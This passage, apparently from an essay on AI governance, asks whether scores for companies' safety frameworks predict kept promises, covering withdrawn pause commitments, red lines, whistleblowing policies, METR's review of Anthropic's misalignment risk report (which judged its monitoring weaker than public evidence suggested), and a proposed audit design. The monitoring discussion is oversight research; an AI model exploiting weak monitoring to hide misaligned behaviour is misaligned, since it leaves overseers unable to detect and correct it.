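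These cases show a weakness in using framework scores to predict whether companies will keep their promises. SaferAI gave both OpenAI and Anthropic 50% for their promises to halt development. Anthropic removed its promise in February 2026, and OpenAI acted on its promise six months later. A rater could not have predicted from the wording of the two frameworks alone which promise would last.

### Inside the red lines

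A company's conduct can trouble people even when the company appears to have kept every promise. For example, Anthropic's technology was reportedly used in the strike on a school in Iran. Dario Amodei said this use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

That answer is weak evidence of compliance, because Amodei did not know how the military had used the system and so could not confirm that it had stayed within the limits. A rater could give such limits a lower score if the company has no way to check that customers observe them.

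Anthropic has also kept to these limits when doing so was expensive. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The two episodes are consistent, because the company defended the limits it had written and its critics think those limits allow too much. Assessors therefore still need to judge what a company has promised, even when there is evidence that it keeps its promises.

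Whistleblowing policies raise a different problem, already seen at Meta, where the company's conduct undermined a reasonable text. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in the index that have published one. Reviewers credited the better policies for features such as anonymous reporting and protection against retaliation, but found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud also did not match their policies. Some of this evidence consists of complaints and allegations that the companies may dispute.

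### What a reviewer found in the withheld evidence

All these judgements depend on what outsiders can see. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy replaced the promise to pause with more openness, including regular risk reports. In some circumstances it also requires a review by outsiders with no financial interest in Anthropic. These reviewers may publish their criticism, and Anthropic may withhold material from them only for legal reasons. Williams and Freund welcomed the reports but noted that Anthropic would still largely be assessing itself, because the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

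METR's work shows how much access can matter. In October 2026 it published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

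METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who rated Anthropic on its published documents would therefore probably have overrated its monitoring, though this does not mean that the company broke a promise. Anthropic's framework had the highest score in both SaferAI's study and the AI Safety Index. Anthropic did at least have a report that an outsider could check, and similar reviews of its competitors might find larger gaps, so the result cannot show that it is worse than they are.

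### How to test prediction

The evidence so far consists of a few correlations and a collection of cases, most of them known because a company or a journalist chose to publish them. A proper test would compare documents' scores from a known date with the companies' later conduct, as checked by independent auditors.

Researchers could begin by archiving the current framework of each company and recording the scores that several raters gave it. Before anything happens, they would list the promises in each document, with the date or event that makes each one fall due. Two years later, auditors with access to internal records, who had not seen the scores, would put each promise into one of six groups:

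- kept in full;
- kept late;
- kept only in letter;
- broken;
- withdrawn before it fell due;
- not yet due.

Auditors would need to exclude the last two groups when calculating how many promises a company kept. Otherwise a company could improve its record by withdrawing a difficult promise, or get credit for a pause it never had to make.

Comparing companies would not be enough, because there are so few. With twelve frameworks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.6 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Researchers could learn more by comparing promises within each company. Suppose each of the twelve companies made 20 promises that fell due, half with high scores for wording and half with low ones. If the companies kept 96 of the 120 high-scoring promises (80%) and 72 of the 120 low-scoring ones (60%), that would be fairly good evidence that the scores predict whether promises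 are kept. The evidence would be weaker than if the 240 promises were unrelated, because the same managers decide whether to keep each of a company's promises.

Vague promises could distort even this comparison, because they are easy to keep. A company that keeps all ten of its vague promises has a better record than one that keeps seven of its ten precise promises, but it may still be more dangerous. The auditors should therefore also measure some conduct in the same way at every company, whatever it has promised. They could check whether the company tested each model before its staff began to use it widely, whether it held back models whose safeguards were not ready, and how quickly it reported serious incidents.

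Some of this information already exists, including the incident reports that California requires. Anthropic's old and new policies both promise an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. The review doesn't cover results, but it would be much more useful for testing ratings if the reviewer published a finding for each promise. For withdrawn promises, the reviewer could also record how soon each would have applied, because a promise withdrawn two months before it would have applied deserves more suspicion than one revised years ahead.
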